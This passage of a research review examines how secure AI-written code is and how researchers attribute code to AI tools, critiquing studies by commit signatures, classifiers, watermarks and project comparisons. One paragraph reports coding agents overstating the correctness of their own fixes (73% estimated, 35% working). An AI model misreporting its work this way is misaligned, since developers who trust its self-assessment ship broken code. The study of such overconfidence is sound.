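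The choice of flaws affects the results as much here as in Veracode's tests. Gemini would have looked clearly helpful if Jost and colleagues had scored only password storage and SQL injection, and useless if they had scored only the other three flaws. An all-or-nothing measure like the one in the security API study is even stricter, because an assistant could remove half the flaws from every program without making any program fully secure.

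Most of these experiments also told people to think about security, or at least told them that the tasks were about it. Given how much a single sentence changed the results in the password study, ordinary code is probably less secure than the code in these experiments, both with and without AI. Nobody knows whether the gap between code written with AI and code written without it would be the same in ordinary work.

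### Code that nobody reads

In all of these experiments, a person had the code on screen and decided what to submit, but a shrinking share of development work is done this way. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents in their own projects, found that in 41% of cases the agent wrote more than 99% of the code its user committed. Agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only 3% of turns.

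A user who doesn't read the code can't edit it, and editing seems to have mattered. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure answers in the assistant group differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested, so these participants rarely got a secure answer by accepting what it offered. This doesn't show that editing made the code safe, because the people who made those edits may have been the ones who knew most about security.

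People may also understand less of the code they own when they build it with an agent. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which follows someone without software training who built a healthcare platform with an agent, cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues. People with agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less, and they lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the program without the agent. If people in that position rate the security of their program, the rating will reflect their trust in the agent more than the code itself.

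Developers who ask the agent to judge the code instead may get an overconfident answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a finished fix was correct. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73% across 100 tasks, but only 35% of the fixes worked. Telling agents to look for bugs rather than confirm that the code was right reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. These tasks tested whether the code worked, not whether it was secure, and newer models may judge themselves more accurately.

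To study the effect of accepting code without reading it, researchers would have to give all participants the same agent and have only half of them read its code before accepting it. They would then compare the flaws that remain in each group's programs and how secure each group believes its programs are.

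## How researchers tell AI-written code from human code

To compare the security of AI-written and human code in real projects, researchers have to work out which code a model wrote, a task called attribution. Attribution errors can hide a real difference or create a false one.

### Signatures in the commit history

The easiest method is to look for a tool's signature. When Claude Code commits a change, it normally adds a line to the end of the commit message:

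```
Show a customer's orders on the lookup page

Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

Some agents, such as Devin, commit from their own accounts. Researchers search the author and co-author fields for tool names and usually treat all other commits as human. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), for example, searched for "claude", "cursor", "copilot" and the names of other popular agents, and labelled the remaining commits "non-agent".

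Agents leave other traces, which Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) list by tool in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. These include instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, and branches (separate lines of work on the code) whose names start with "codex/". But the researchers consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether someone used an assistant that completes code in the editor, so the "human" group in a signature study contains an unknown amount of code from assistants.

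How many AI-written commits researchers find depends heavily on which traces they search for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. In the October 2025 version they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 of them (3.3%) came from the tool's own account. They found nearly all the others through signatures in the commit message. In samples they checked by hand, every match on an account was correct, as were 75% of the matches on message signatures in that version and about 90% in a later one. Some matches on author names were false because the author was a person called Claude.

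Many projects "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one, which can remove the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus think this is why they could identify only 843 commits by Codex, even though another dataset contained 814,522 of its pull requests. Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in that dataset. A study that looks at only commits or only pull requests can therefore miss almost all of a leading agent's work.

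Users can also turn signatures off. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found 7,680 new projects whose file lists showed signs of an agent. In 27% of them, the researchers could not link any commit to an agent. Some of those projects' developers may have set up an agent and never used it, but in other projects the agent's commits probably have no signature.

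Signatures can also credit an AI tool that wrote none of the code. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default setting in its code editor, VS Code, so that it added a line to commit messages naming Copilot as a co-author. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that this happened even when Copilot had not helped. According to heise online's *WTF*, some users deleted the line by hand but found it in the published commit anyway. The mobile-phone standards body 3GPP opened an issue, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to get the line removed from one of its commits. Anyone who counts signatures from that spring will therefore attribute some human-written code to Copilot.

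Missing signatures usually make AI-written and human code look more alike than they are, because some AI-written code is counted as human. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in a widely used dataset, which found that 5.0% explicitly named an agent. Results can also be biased if the teams that leave signatures on differ from those that remove them. For example, if careful teams disclose their use of AI and careless teams don't, signed commits will make AI-written code look safer than it is. The bias could equally run the other way, and researchers can't tell which from the signatures alone.

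### What authors say about their own code

Programmers sometimes mention in a commit message or comment that they used AI. In their paper on heuristics, Robbes and colleagues describe two studies that searched GitHub for such mentions. Tufano and colleagues analyzed 467 cases involving ChatGPT, and Xiao and colleagues found more than 1,200 involving ChatGPT or Copilot.

These remarks show what people do with AI, because programmers often explain it. They can't be used to count how much code is AI-written, because people may mention AI only when its help seems remarkable, and may leave it out if the project bans it. Researchers searching for these remarks also have to separate "ChatGPT wrote this function" from "this function sends a question to ChatGPT".

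Denials are just as hard to check. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines. The commits had no agent signature, and nothing else in the record shows who was right.

### Classifiers that learn style

Researchers can use a classifier to detect AI-written code without the programmer's cooperation. They collect code they know people wrote and code they know a model wrote, train the classifier to tell the two apart, and then apply it to code of unknown origin.

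Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, did this for Python in five steps:

1. They collected about 4,000 human-written functions, including a sample from 2018, before capable coding models existed.
2. They had one model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. This gave them a human and an AI version of the same job.
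3. They trained a classifier on these pairs, starting from GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code.
4. They ran it on functions that programmers in the United States and five other countries had put on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. They kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines.
5. They corrected the result for the classifier's known errors.

The *Science* version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US. The preprint's estimates for the other countries ranged from 11.7% in China to 24.3% in Germany. The data end in December 2024, just before coding agents came into wide use.

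The correction in the last step works for any classifier. Suppose it flags a share *r* of AI-written functions (its recall) and a share *f* of human ones (its false positive rate). If the true share of AI-written functions is *y*, the share it flags overall is:

**measured share = r × y + f × (1 − y)**

Solving for *y* gives:

**y = (measured share − f) / (r − f)**

If a classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, and flags 34% of all functions in a sample, the true share of AI-written functions is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

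The classifier's estimates are reliable only if its error rates on real code match those in testing. Daniotti and colleagues could partly check this because their data begin before the tools were released. Their estimate of the share of AI-written code in the US was about 0% in 2020 and jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the classifier had been mislabeling ordinary human code as AI-written, the 2020 estimate would probably have been higher.

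That check can't rule out later errors. If programmers have picked up habits from AI-written code, the classifier may flag more human functions in 2024 than it did in 2020, and the 29% would be too high. The figure could also be too low, because three OpenAI models generated the AI functions in the training set from tidy descriptions, and the classifier may miss AI-written code that someone generated inside a real project and then edited.

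Daniotti's classifier had an AUC of 0.964 in testing. This means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Classifiers do much worse on real commits. Horikawa and colleagues took 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, removed the agents' signatures, and tested whether detectors could still recognize the agents' work. The best score on the full test set was 0.859, and most of the evidence was in the commit message. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. Detectors given only the code change scored at most 0.716. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) also found that agents' commit messages identify them more than their code does. Someone who writes the commit message by hand therefore removes most of the evidence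 that an agent wrote the code.

A detector with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms when AI-written code is rare. Agents made 5.9% of the commits in Horikawa's test, or 590 in every 10,000. The most precise detector caught about 293 of those, but it also flagged about 590 of the 9,410 human commits, so only a third of the commits it flagged were labelled as agents'. The real proportion may be a bit higher, because some of the "human" commits could be unsigned AI work. Researchers can use the correction formula to fix an estimate of the overall share of AI-written code, but not to find which commits are mislabelled, and a study comparing flaws in AI and human code relies on the label of each commit.

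Classifiers can also perform worse on new agents and as commits change over time. A detector based on the words in messages and code scored 0.524 on Claude Code, little better than guessing, when its training data included other agents but not Claude Code. Another detector was trained once and never updated. Its score on Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 in ten months, then recovered to 0.78. Horikawa and colleagues suggest this happened because, for a while, fewer of Copilot's commits used a standard message template. Human commits also came to have longer messages and more changed lines per file. Such changes alone could make a classifier's estimate of AI use rise or fall.

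### Watermarks and makers' records

A company can build a watermark into its model's output. A model writes one token at a time and often has several good options, so the company can use a secret key to favor some of them. A reader wouldn't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens and calculate how likely that number would be by chance. This makes the rate of false alarms much easier to control than with a style classifier.

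Code leaves less room for a watermark than prose does. In the shop's safe database query, the variable names can vary but the SQL keywords are almost fixed, so renaming the variables could remove much of the watermark. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, also point out that watermarking requires whoever runs the model to cooperate and can't be applied to existing code. Even if every large company watermarked its models' code, researchers would miss code from open-weight models that people run without a watermark.

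The maker of a tool can also record what the tool writes. A study at Meta, cited by Robbes and colleagues, found that the assistant CodeCompose generated 8% of the company's code and that programmers accepted 22% of its suggestions. These records include completions that leave no trace in a repository. But they cover only one company's tools, outsiders can rarely check them, and a programmer may delete an accepted suggestion before committing the code.

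Complete transcripts of coding sessions are even more informative. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) includes them for a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, over 25 sessions and 678 instructions from the user. They show which instruction or discovery led to each piece of code. They also show that 14.3% of the times Claude generated code, it made an error that the program's tests caught before the commit, and none of those errors appear in the commit history. Few projects have such complete records, though. Leith notes that the SWE-chat dataset, which covers 205 repositories, has a median of only eight recorded sessions per repository.

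### Code that a person and a model both edited

Most of these methods give each piece of code a single author, but real code often has several. Suppose an agent writes the shop's lookup page with a safe query. A month later, a programmer adds a second search box and joins its text into the query, which opens the page to SQL injection. A study that labels whole files by who created them would count this as a flaw in AI-written code. One that labels commits would count it as a human flaw, as long as it traced the flaw to the right commit. But a study that labels commits can also count a person's flaw as the AI's if an agent reformats the unsafe query and so becomes the last to have changed those lines.

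Such editing is common. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests in which 45.1% of the merged ones underwent further changes, including bug fixes. In another study they cite, people made most of the later changes to files that agents had created.

Daniotti's 80% rule helps because it leaves out functions where a commit changed only a few lines, but it doesn't account for edits that someone makes before committing. Khosravani and Mockus advise reading a signature in a commit message as a sign that an agent "touched" the commit, not that it wrote everything in it. Even someone with the full history would have to decide how much editing makes AI-written code human. A third category for mixed code would avoid that choice and let researchers check whether flaws tend to appear when work passes between a person and a model.

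### A full case: 1,000 popular projects

Wang and colleagues studied security by using a classifier to label code as AI-written or human-written. They applied it to the files changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks). They also applied it to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, pairing each piece of vulnerable code with its fix.

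The detector combines five existing programs built to recognize AI-written prose. It first runs the program that raises the fewest false alarms, and labels the code AI-written if that program's confidence score for AI authorship is above 90%. Otherwise, it averages the scores of all five, counting the first program's score twice, and labels the code AI-written if the average is at least 0.53.

According to these labels, people introduced more than three quarters of the vulnerabilities. The AI-labelled ones differed in some ways but not others:

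- **Flaw types:** The AI share was highest for CWE-1236 (50.7%) and CWE-916 (43.1%). In the official catalogue, CWE-1236 means failing to neutralize formulas in a spreadsheet export, and CWE-916 means storing passwords with a hash that is too quick to compute, though Wang and colleagues describe both differently. About 63% of the AI-labelled flaws involved input validation or encoding, and about 10% involved access control.
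- **Severity:** The median CVSS score was 7.0 for AI-labelled flaws and 7.1 for human ones, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant.
- **Network exposure:** Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-labelled flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones.

If the labels are right, AI introduces flaws that are about as severe as people's but easier for attackers to reach.

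### What the detector's errors do to the results

Wang and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of human and AI-written files. It caught 72.2% of the AI-written files (a recall of 0.722), and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written (a precision of 0.716). At those rates, the detector would flag about 1,008 files in a test with 1,000 of each kind, 722 of them AI-written and 286 human. Its false positive rate is therefore about 28.6%.

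The shares that Wang and colleagues report for real projects don't correct for this. The correction is:

**true share = (measured share − 0.286) / (0.722 − 0.286)**

| Files | Flagged as AI | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| C# | 45.4% | 38% |
| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Core program logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |
| Tests | 22.3% | −14% |
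| Configuration and data | 9.7% | −43% |

A negative share is impossible, so the detector must make errors at different rates on real files than it did in the test. Even if AI wrote none of the code, its false positive rate can't be much above 25.4% for Java or 9.7% for configuration files. For other files it may be well over 28.6%, so the 39% for TypeScript isn't reliable either.

In the ten projects with the highest AI rates, the detector flagged about 93% of the files. With a recall of 72.2%, it should have flagged only about 72% even if AI had written every one. The detector may be responding partly to a project's style or subject.

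Errors like these also shrink real differences between AI-written and human code. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 files, and the detector has the error rates from the test:

| | AI-written | Human | Total | Share that is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI | 72 | 258 | 330 | 22% |
| Labelled human | 28 | 642 | 670 | 4% |

Both groups consist mostly of human files. Let *A* be the flaw rate in AI-written files and *H* the rate in human ones. The flaw rate is 0.22*A* + 0.78*H* in the first group and 0.04*A* + 0.96*H* in the second. Subtracting one from the other gives:

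**visible difference = (0.22 − 0.04) × (A − H) = 0.18 × (A − H)**

The study would measure only about 18% of the true gap in flaw rates. If 20% of AI-written files and 10% of human files had a flaw, it would find flaws in about 12.2% of files labelled AI-written and 10.4% of those labelled human, a gap of 1.8 percentage points instead of 10. If AI had written half the files, about 44% of the gap would remain.

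This calculation assumes that the human files the detector wrongly flags have flaws as often as other human files, and that the AI-written files it misses have flaws as often as those it catches. If either assumption is false, the detector's errors can exaggerate a difference, reverse it, or create one where none exists.

The severity result is therefore weak evidence that AI-written flaws are no worse than human ones. The AI-labelled group's average severity score was only 0.08 points higher, but the true gap could be nearly half a point if AI really wrote 10% of the vulnerable code.

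The result for network exposure suggests that the detector's errors depend on the kind of code. With a true AI share of 10%, a visible gap of six points would require a real gap of about 34 points, and 113% of AI's flaws would have to be exploitable over a network, which is impossible. A larger AI share would avoid this problem, but the detector flagged less than 25% of the vulnerable code, which is below its false positive rate in the test. A more likely explanation is that the detector tends to flag code for websites. In the test, 56% of the AI-written files were for web and application development, compared with 26% of the human-written files. That tendency would put more flaws that attackers can reach over a network in the detector's AI group, even if people wrote all of them.

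The ranking of flaw types has the same weakness, since spreadsheet exports and password storage are also common in web applications. Chance affects the ranking too, because the types with the fewest cases are the most likely to end up at the top or bottom.

### Further warning signs

All the human samples that Wang and colleagues used to build and test the detector date from 2008 to 2010, so no language model wrote them. But programmers' style and tools have changed since then. TypeScript, the language with the highest AI rate, came out in 2012, so the human samples can't include any.

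Wang and colleagues also report that AI's contribution was 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. The correction raises this figure to between 72% and 90%, which is even less plausible. Daniotti's estimate for American programmers two years later was far lower.

The detector's description conflicts with a test of its parts. As described, the first step can only add AI labels, so removing it should never cause the detector to flag more code. Yet Wang and colleagues report that recall rose from 0.722 to 0.997 without this step. Either the description or one of the results must be wrong, which casts some doubt on the error rates used in the correction.

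The paper by Wang and colleagues also contradicts itself about AI's overall effect. In its breakdown by programming language, AI introduces a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language. In its breakdown over time, AI generally fixes a larger share than it introduces, from 2022 into 2025. The paper concludes from the first result that AI is a net source of vulnerabilities, and from the second that it is a net help.

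According to its abstract, near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, which would support Hanqing Zhao's argument that shared models spread shared bugs. But the results sections contain no measurement of this recurrence.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their main findings depend on the detector's accuracy, and that it could be better at recognizing AI-written code that people have heavily edited. They chose not to analyze its errors extensively, and leave the effect of those errors on their conclusions to future work. A useful first step would be to run the detector on commits from 2019 in the same projects, since almost everything it flagged there would be a false alarm.

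## What public repositories and company data show

Studies of repositories can show how secure AI-written code is once developers have chosen, edited and accepted it in their own projects, which experiments can't. However, researchers can't control who uses AI or what for. Study designs range from counting flaws in code labelled as AI-written, which is the weakest, to following projects before and after they adopt an AI tool, which is the strongest.

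### Snapshots of labelled code

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, collected snippets that programmers had credited to Copilot or a similar tool and scanned them for known weaknesses. They found at least one in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. The 200 flawed snippets contained 628 weaknesses. The most common type, at 18%, was using random values that an attacker could predict. Predictable values are a serious problem in a password-reset link but harmless in a dice game, so the number of real vulnerabilities depends on what the snippets were for.

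Schreiber and Tippe used a larger sample in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025). In February 2024 they searched GitHub for comments that credited an AI tool, with phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". After removing duplicates, text documents and other unsuitable files from the 82,413 results, they analyzed 7,703 files, most of them credited to ChatGPT. CodeQL found no weakness from the CWE catalogue in 87.9% of them. The other 930 or so had 4,241 findings in total. Python had the highest share of files with findings, at 16% to 18.5% depending on the AI tool, compared with about 9% for JavaScript and 2.5% to 7% for TypeScript.

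Fu and colleagues counted snippets, while Schreiber and Tippe counted files and used different scanning methods, so the gap between the two studies doesn't show that AI-written code became safer. Schreiber and Tippe also treated the code below the comment as AI-written, though a person could have written some of it.

Neither study shows whether AI writes less secure code than people do, because neither scanned human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares likely AI-written code with matched human code, and finds that the security differences depend on the programming language. But some of the code may be mislabelled, which can hide or distort a difference, as it may have done in the study by Wang and colleagues.

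### How long flaws survive

A snapshot also doesn't show what happens to the code later. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used signatures to find 302,579 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 projects. They scanned the changed files before and after each commit, and counted a problem as introduced only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. This excluded old flaws that had only moved down the file.

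One of these flaws was much like the one on the shop's lookup page. In Data Formulator, a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that included a table name supplied by the user. The possible SQL injection stayed in the code for several weeks, until a maintainer rewrote that part.

The commits introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 for each one they fixed. Only 1.7% of the commits introduced any. Two scanner rules flagged nearly 60% of the issues, one for file paths that a program builds from unchecked parts and one for unsafe text templates. Some of these issues would become dangerous only if an outsider's input later reached them.

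People also add more flaws than they fix, so the ratio of 1.5 isn't by itself evidence that AI does harm. In *SWE-chat*, which records who wrote each line, commits containing only human code introduced 0.12 security findings per 1,000 added lines and fixed 0.04, a ratio of three to one. That sample is much smaller and the method differs, so comparing the two ratios doesn't show that AI does better.

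Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the problems were still there. This figure covers problems of every kind, and about 89% of those introduced were maintainability problems such as unused variables, so the rate for security issues alone could be quite different.

| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
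| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The older groups of commits don't have fewer problems left, as they should if projects were steadily cleaning up. Perhaps most of the problems that ever disappear do so within weeks, and the rest stay. The older commits may also come from different projects and tools from the newer ones. A problem counts as gone if someone deletes the whole file, so its disappearance doesn't mean anyone noticed it.

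The overall rate may also depend heavily on a few commits. Liu and colleagues checked 99 problems by hand, and the error rates they reported imply that 48 were still present, about twice the share in the full data. The gap could exist because a few commits added thousands of problems in files that were soon deleted.

Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because commits without a signature may also contain AI-written code. Their study therefore can't show whether flaws last longer in AI-written code than in human-written code.

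### Pull requests from coding agents

AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents, allows some comparisons between agents and people. It contains 932,791 pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and ends on August 1, 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents people use now. Most of the security studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars. Codex opened 65% of these, so an average across agents mostly describes Codex.

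*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with human ones by searching the added lines for text patterns linked to eight types of flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents were less likely to write passwords or keys into the code (0.9% against 2.2%). Comparisons on set tasks found the opposite, perhaps because the agents in this study were working inside real projects. The rates varied between agents, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code.

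The study has the usual limits of static analysis, and its human and agent pull requests were also less well matched than they seem. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects in which agents also worked, but appears to have compared them with agents' pull requests from all 2,807 projects. One analysis includes 17,756 pull requests by Codex, although all the agents together opened only 9,750 in those 810 projects.

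That analysis measured how often projects undid a change within 90 days of merging it. The rate was 6.1% for changes by Codex, 11.5% for changes by people and 14.5% for changes by Devin. Kraishan counted a change as undone if a later commit to the same file had a message about reverting something, so some of those commits may have undone a different change.

Agents also open pull requests meant to improve security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 of them, about 4% of the AIDev subset. Few patched a known vulnerability. More often, they added tests, documentation, safer settings or better error handling. Maintainers took longer to review these pull requests than agents' other pull requests and merged a smaller share of them. Rejection was more closely associated with complicated changes and wordy descriptions than with the security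 topic.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) searched the same subset with a narrower filter and kept 675 pull requests. Maintainers had merged 52.4% and closed 32.4% without merging, and the rest were still open. The researchers scanned each project with and without the change, and the scanner reported that 104 of the pull requests (15.4%) introduced at least one new flaw.

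The finding that 15.4% of AI-written changes meant to improve security added a flaw may overstate the problem. More than a third of the 853 findings concerned inefficient regular expressions, text-search patterns that an attacker can sometimes stall with carefully chosen input. A single pull request, which its project rejected, accounted for 109 findings. The researchers didn't scan human security fixes, so it isn't clear how unusual 15.4% is.

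Most of the agents' pull requests to Python projects in AIDev led to no written discussion. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 of these "silent" pull requests, which someone had merged or closed without a comment. Overall, 98.5% did not change the number of vulnerabilities that the scanner found in the project. The share ranged from 93% to 100%, depending on the agent and the outcome.

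This result is weaker than it sounds, because a pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another also leaves the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, and many pull requests don't touch code where a vulnerability could appear. Codex opened all but 205 of the silent pull requests, so the percentages for the other agents are based on small samples.

Strangely, for most agents, the type of flaw introduced most often was also the type fixed most often, in exactly the same percentage of pull requests. Hasan and colleagues checked these cases by hand and attributed the match to coincidence. The comparison may instead have counted an existing flaw as fixed in one place and introduced in another when the code around it moved.

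Maintainers can read a pull request and merge it without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it. Still, there are signs that people review agents' work less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Comments per 1,000 changed lines fell for both groups, and by June 2026 they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for AI pull requests and 46% for the others.

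### Figures from Apiiro and CodeRabbit

Companies can study code that isn't public on GitHub. In September 2025, Apiiro, which sells software for finding and managing security risks in code, published *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities*, based on several thousand developers at very large companies. It reported that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits as those without. By June 2025, AI-written code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month, ten times as many as in December 2024.

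Dividing the tenfold rise in findings by the fourfold difference in commits doesn't show that each piece of code became 2.5 times as dangerous, because the commit figure compares two groups of developers and the findings figure compares two months. If the companies had ten times as much AI-written code in June as in December, the findings in it would have risen tenfold even if the rate of flaws hadn't changed. The developers who used AI may also have been the busiest ones before they had it, and commits vary in how much code they contain.

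Besides vulnerabilities in the sense used here, Apiiro's "findings" include exposed passwords, risky outside components and badly configured cloud services, some of which an attacker could never use. Apiiro also reported that simple mistakes had become rarer while design flaws had become more common. That would fit the tests in which models did well on familiar patterns but left out broader protections. Outsiders can't check Apiiro's claim, however, because the code is private.

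CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing pull requests, published its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* in December 2025. The report compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI with 150 that didn't. Those with signs of AI had about 1.7 times as many problems overall and about 1.6 times as many security problems. The figure of 2.74 times that often appears in headlines is only for cross-site scripting (XSS).

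CodeRabbit's ratios are per pull request, and longer pull requests can contain more mistakes. If the AI group's pull requests were 1.6 times as long, the density of security problems would be the same in both groups. The human group has only 150 pull requests, so the ratio for any single type of flaw is also uncertain. Both companies sell a remedy for the problem they measured, but a more basic weakness of their comparisons is that people don't decide at random when to use AI.

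### Different files, different people, younger projects

A selection effect is a difference between two groups that comes from how their members were selected. Suppose a team has an agent write its tests and documentation, while people write the login page and the payment code. The agent's files will have fewer vulnerabilities even if it is careless, because they contain little to attack. If the agent instead builds the website and people write the documentation, the same agent will look dangerous.

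Size may explain why so many of Claude Code's pull requests in Kraishan's data contained a suspicious pattern. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. The number of suspicious patterns per line differed negligibly between people and each of the agents. When Kraishan sorted pull requests into five size groups, the agents had fewer suspicious patterns per line than people only in the largest group, so their apparent advantage doesn't hold for most pull requests.

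Differences in security may also reflect who is using the AI and for what. *SWE-chat* found 0.47 new security findings per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, nearly four times the rate for human-only commits (0.12). Commits that people and agents wrote together had a rate of 0.15. The study's line-by-line records remove much of the guesswork about authorship, but the higher rate may not be due to leaving AI code unedited. Someone who lets an agent write everything may know less about security or may be building a quick prototype, and the study doesn't adjust the security rates for either.

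The types of file probably differ too. A third of the findings came from one rule about build settings, which flags projects that refer to someone else's tool by a label the tool's owner can later attach to different code. This is a real risk, but a different one from an injection flaw in the program itself. If people often ask agents to set up automatic builds, that rule alone could explain much of the gap.

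The rates are also sensitive to very large commits. The rate for all commits combined was 0.13, so close to the human-only rate that commits written almost entirely by agents must have supplied less than 6% of the added lines, even though they came from 41% of sessions. Some of the other commits must therefore have been enormous, and such commits often contain copied libraries or generated files. Those files add many lines but perhaps few findings, which would make human-written code look safer than it is.

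A project's age can also distort comparisons. Half of the projects in the largest study of Cursor were less than about a year and a half old when the researchers collected the data. Young projects grow and gain flaws quickly, with or without AI, so comparing them with mature ones would confuse the effects of age with those of the tool.

### Before and after Cursor

Comparing a project with its own past removes many of these differences, since its programming language, purpose and much of its team stay the same. But a team may adopt a coding agent because it is about to start a burst of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison can still mislead. In four projects that adopted OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, combined commits rose from 151 before adoption to 752 afterwards, and one project's rose 103-fold. Khosravani and Mockus, who give this example, warn that such raw comparisons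 don't measure the agent's effect.

Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by comparing projects that adopted the tool with projects that didn't. Suppose a project has 1,000 scanner warnings before it adopts Cursor and 1,500 six months later, while a similar project without Cursor goes from 1,000 to 1,150. The first project gained 500 warnings, but it would probably have gained 150 of them anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 350 warnings. The method assumes that both projects would have gained the same number of warnings if neither had adopted Cursor.

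*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file by March 2025 with 1,380 projects that had no such file but used the same programming language and had similar activity in the preceding months. The study tracked both groups month by month and estimated how the adopters would have developed without Cursor.

On average, projects that adopted Cursor added 29% more lines of code a month than expected, but nearly all of the gain came in the first two months. Scanner warnings rose by 30% and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%, and both stayed up.

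These estimates could still be wrong for several reasons:

- **Timing:** A team might adopt Cursor in the same month that it hires people or starts a major feature. The two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible, but it can't rule out a change that arrived together with Cursor.
- **Hidden AI use:** Projects in the comparison group may have used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace. The study therefore measures what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time, which probably already included some AI.
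- **Unknown intensity:** A settings file shows that someone tried Cursor, not how much the team used it. In projects where the people who edited that file made at least 80% of the commits, the effects on warnings and complexity were stronger, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

The result for warnings depends on how the researchers treat growth in the codebase. He and colleagues also fitted a model of how a project's size, speed and quality affect one another over time. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings (an estimated fall of about 1%), and the size of the codebase accounted for most of the change in warnings. The effect on complexity shrank to 9% but remained significant.

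The 30% is a rise in total warnings, while the adjusted result is closer to a measure of density and provides no evidence that Cursor makes each line worse. The two results are harder to reconcile because He and colleagues list lines of code among the factors their main model also adjusted for. If that adjustment worked, code growth shouldn't explain the whole 30%.

"Warnings" here also combines security problems with ordinary bugs and code that is hard to maintain. A project could have 30% more warnings and no more vulnerabilities, or the reverse. The study doesn't report security warnings separately, although people often cite it as evidence about security.

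*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies the same method to coding agents. It dates adoption to a project's first pull request by an agent, and separates projects that had already used AI in their code editors from those with no visible sign of it. Without that separation, a project that switched from one AI tool to another would count as new to AI.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects that adopted AI agents by whether their repositories contain written instructions for AI tools. It links these files, which 273 of the 509 projects had, to a smaller loss of quality after adoption. If the files caused the difference, adding them would be an easy way to limit that loss, but the projects that had them were also far more popular and active, and a team that writes instructions for its agents may also review code more carefully. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences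 between projects, but not the effect of good habits on how a team responds to a new tool. To separate the effect of the files from that of the habits, researchers could give the same instruction files to a random half of the projects that are about to adopt an agent, and then count the security flaws in both halves.

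## What published vulnerability records show

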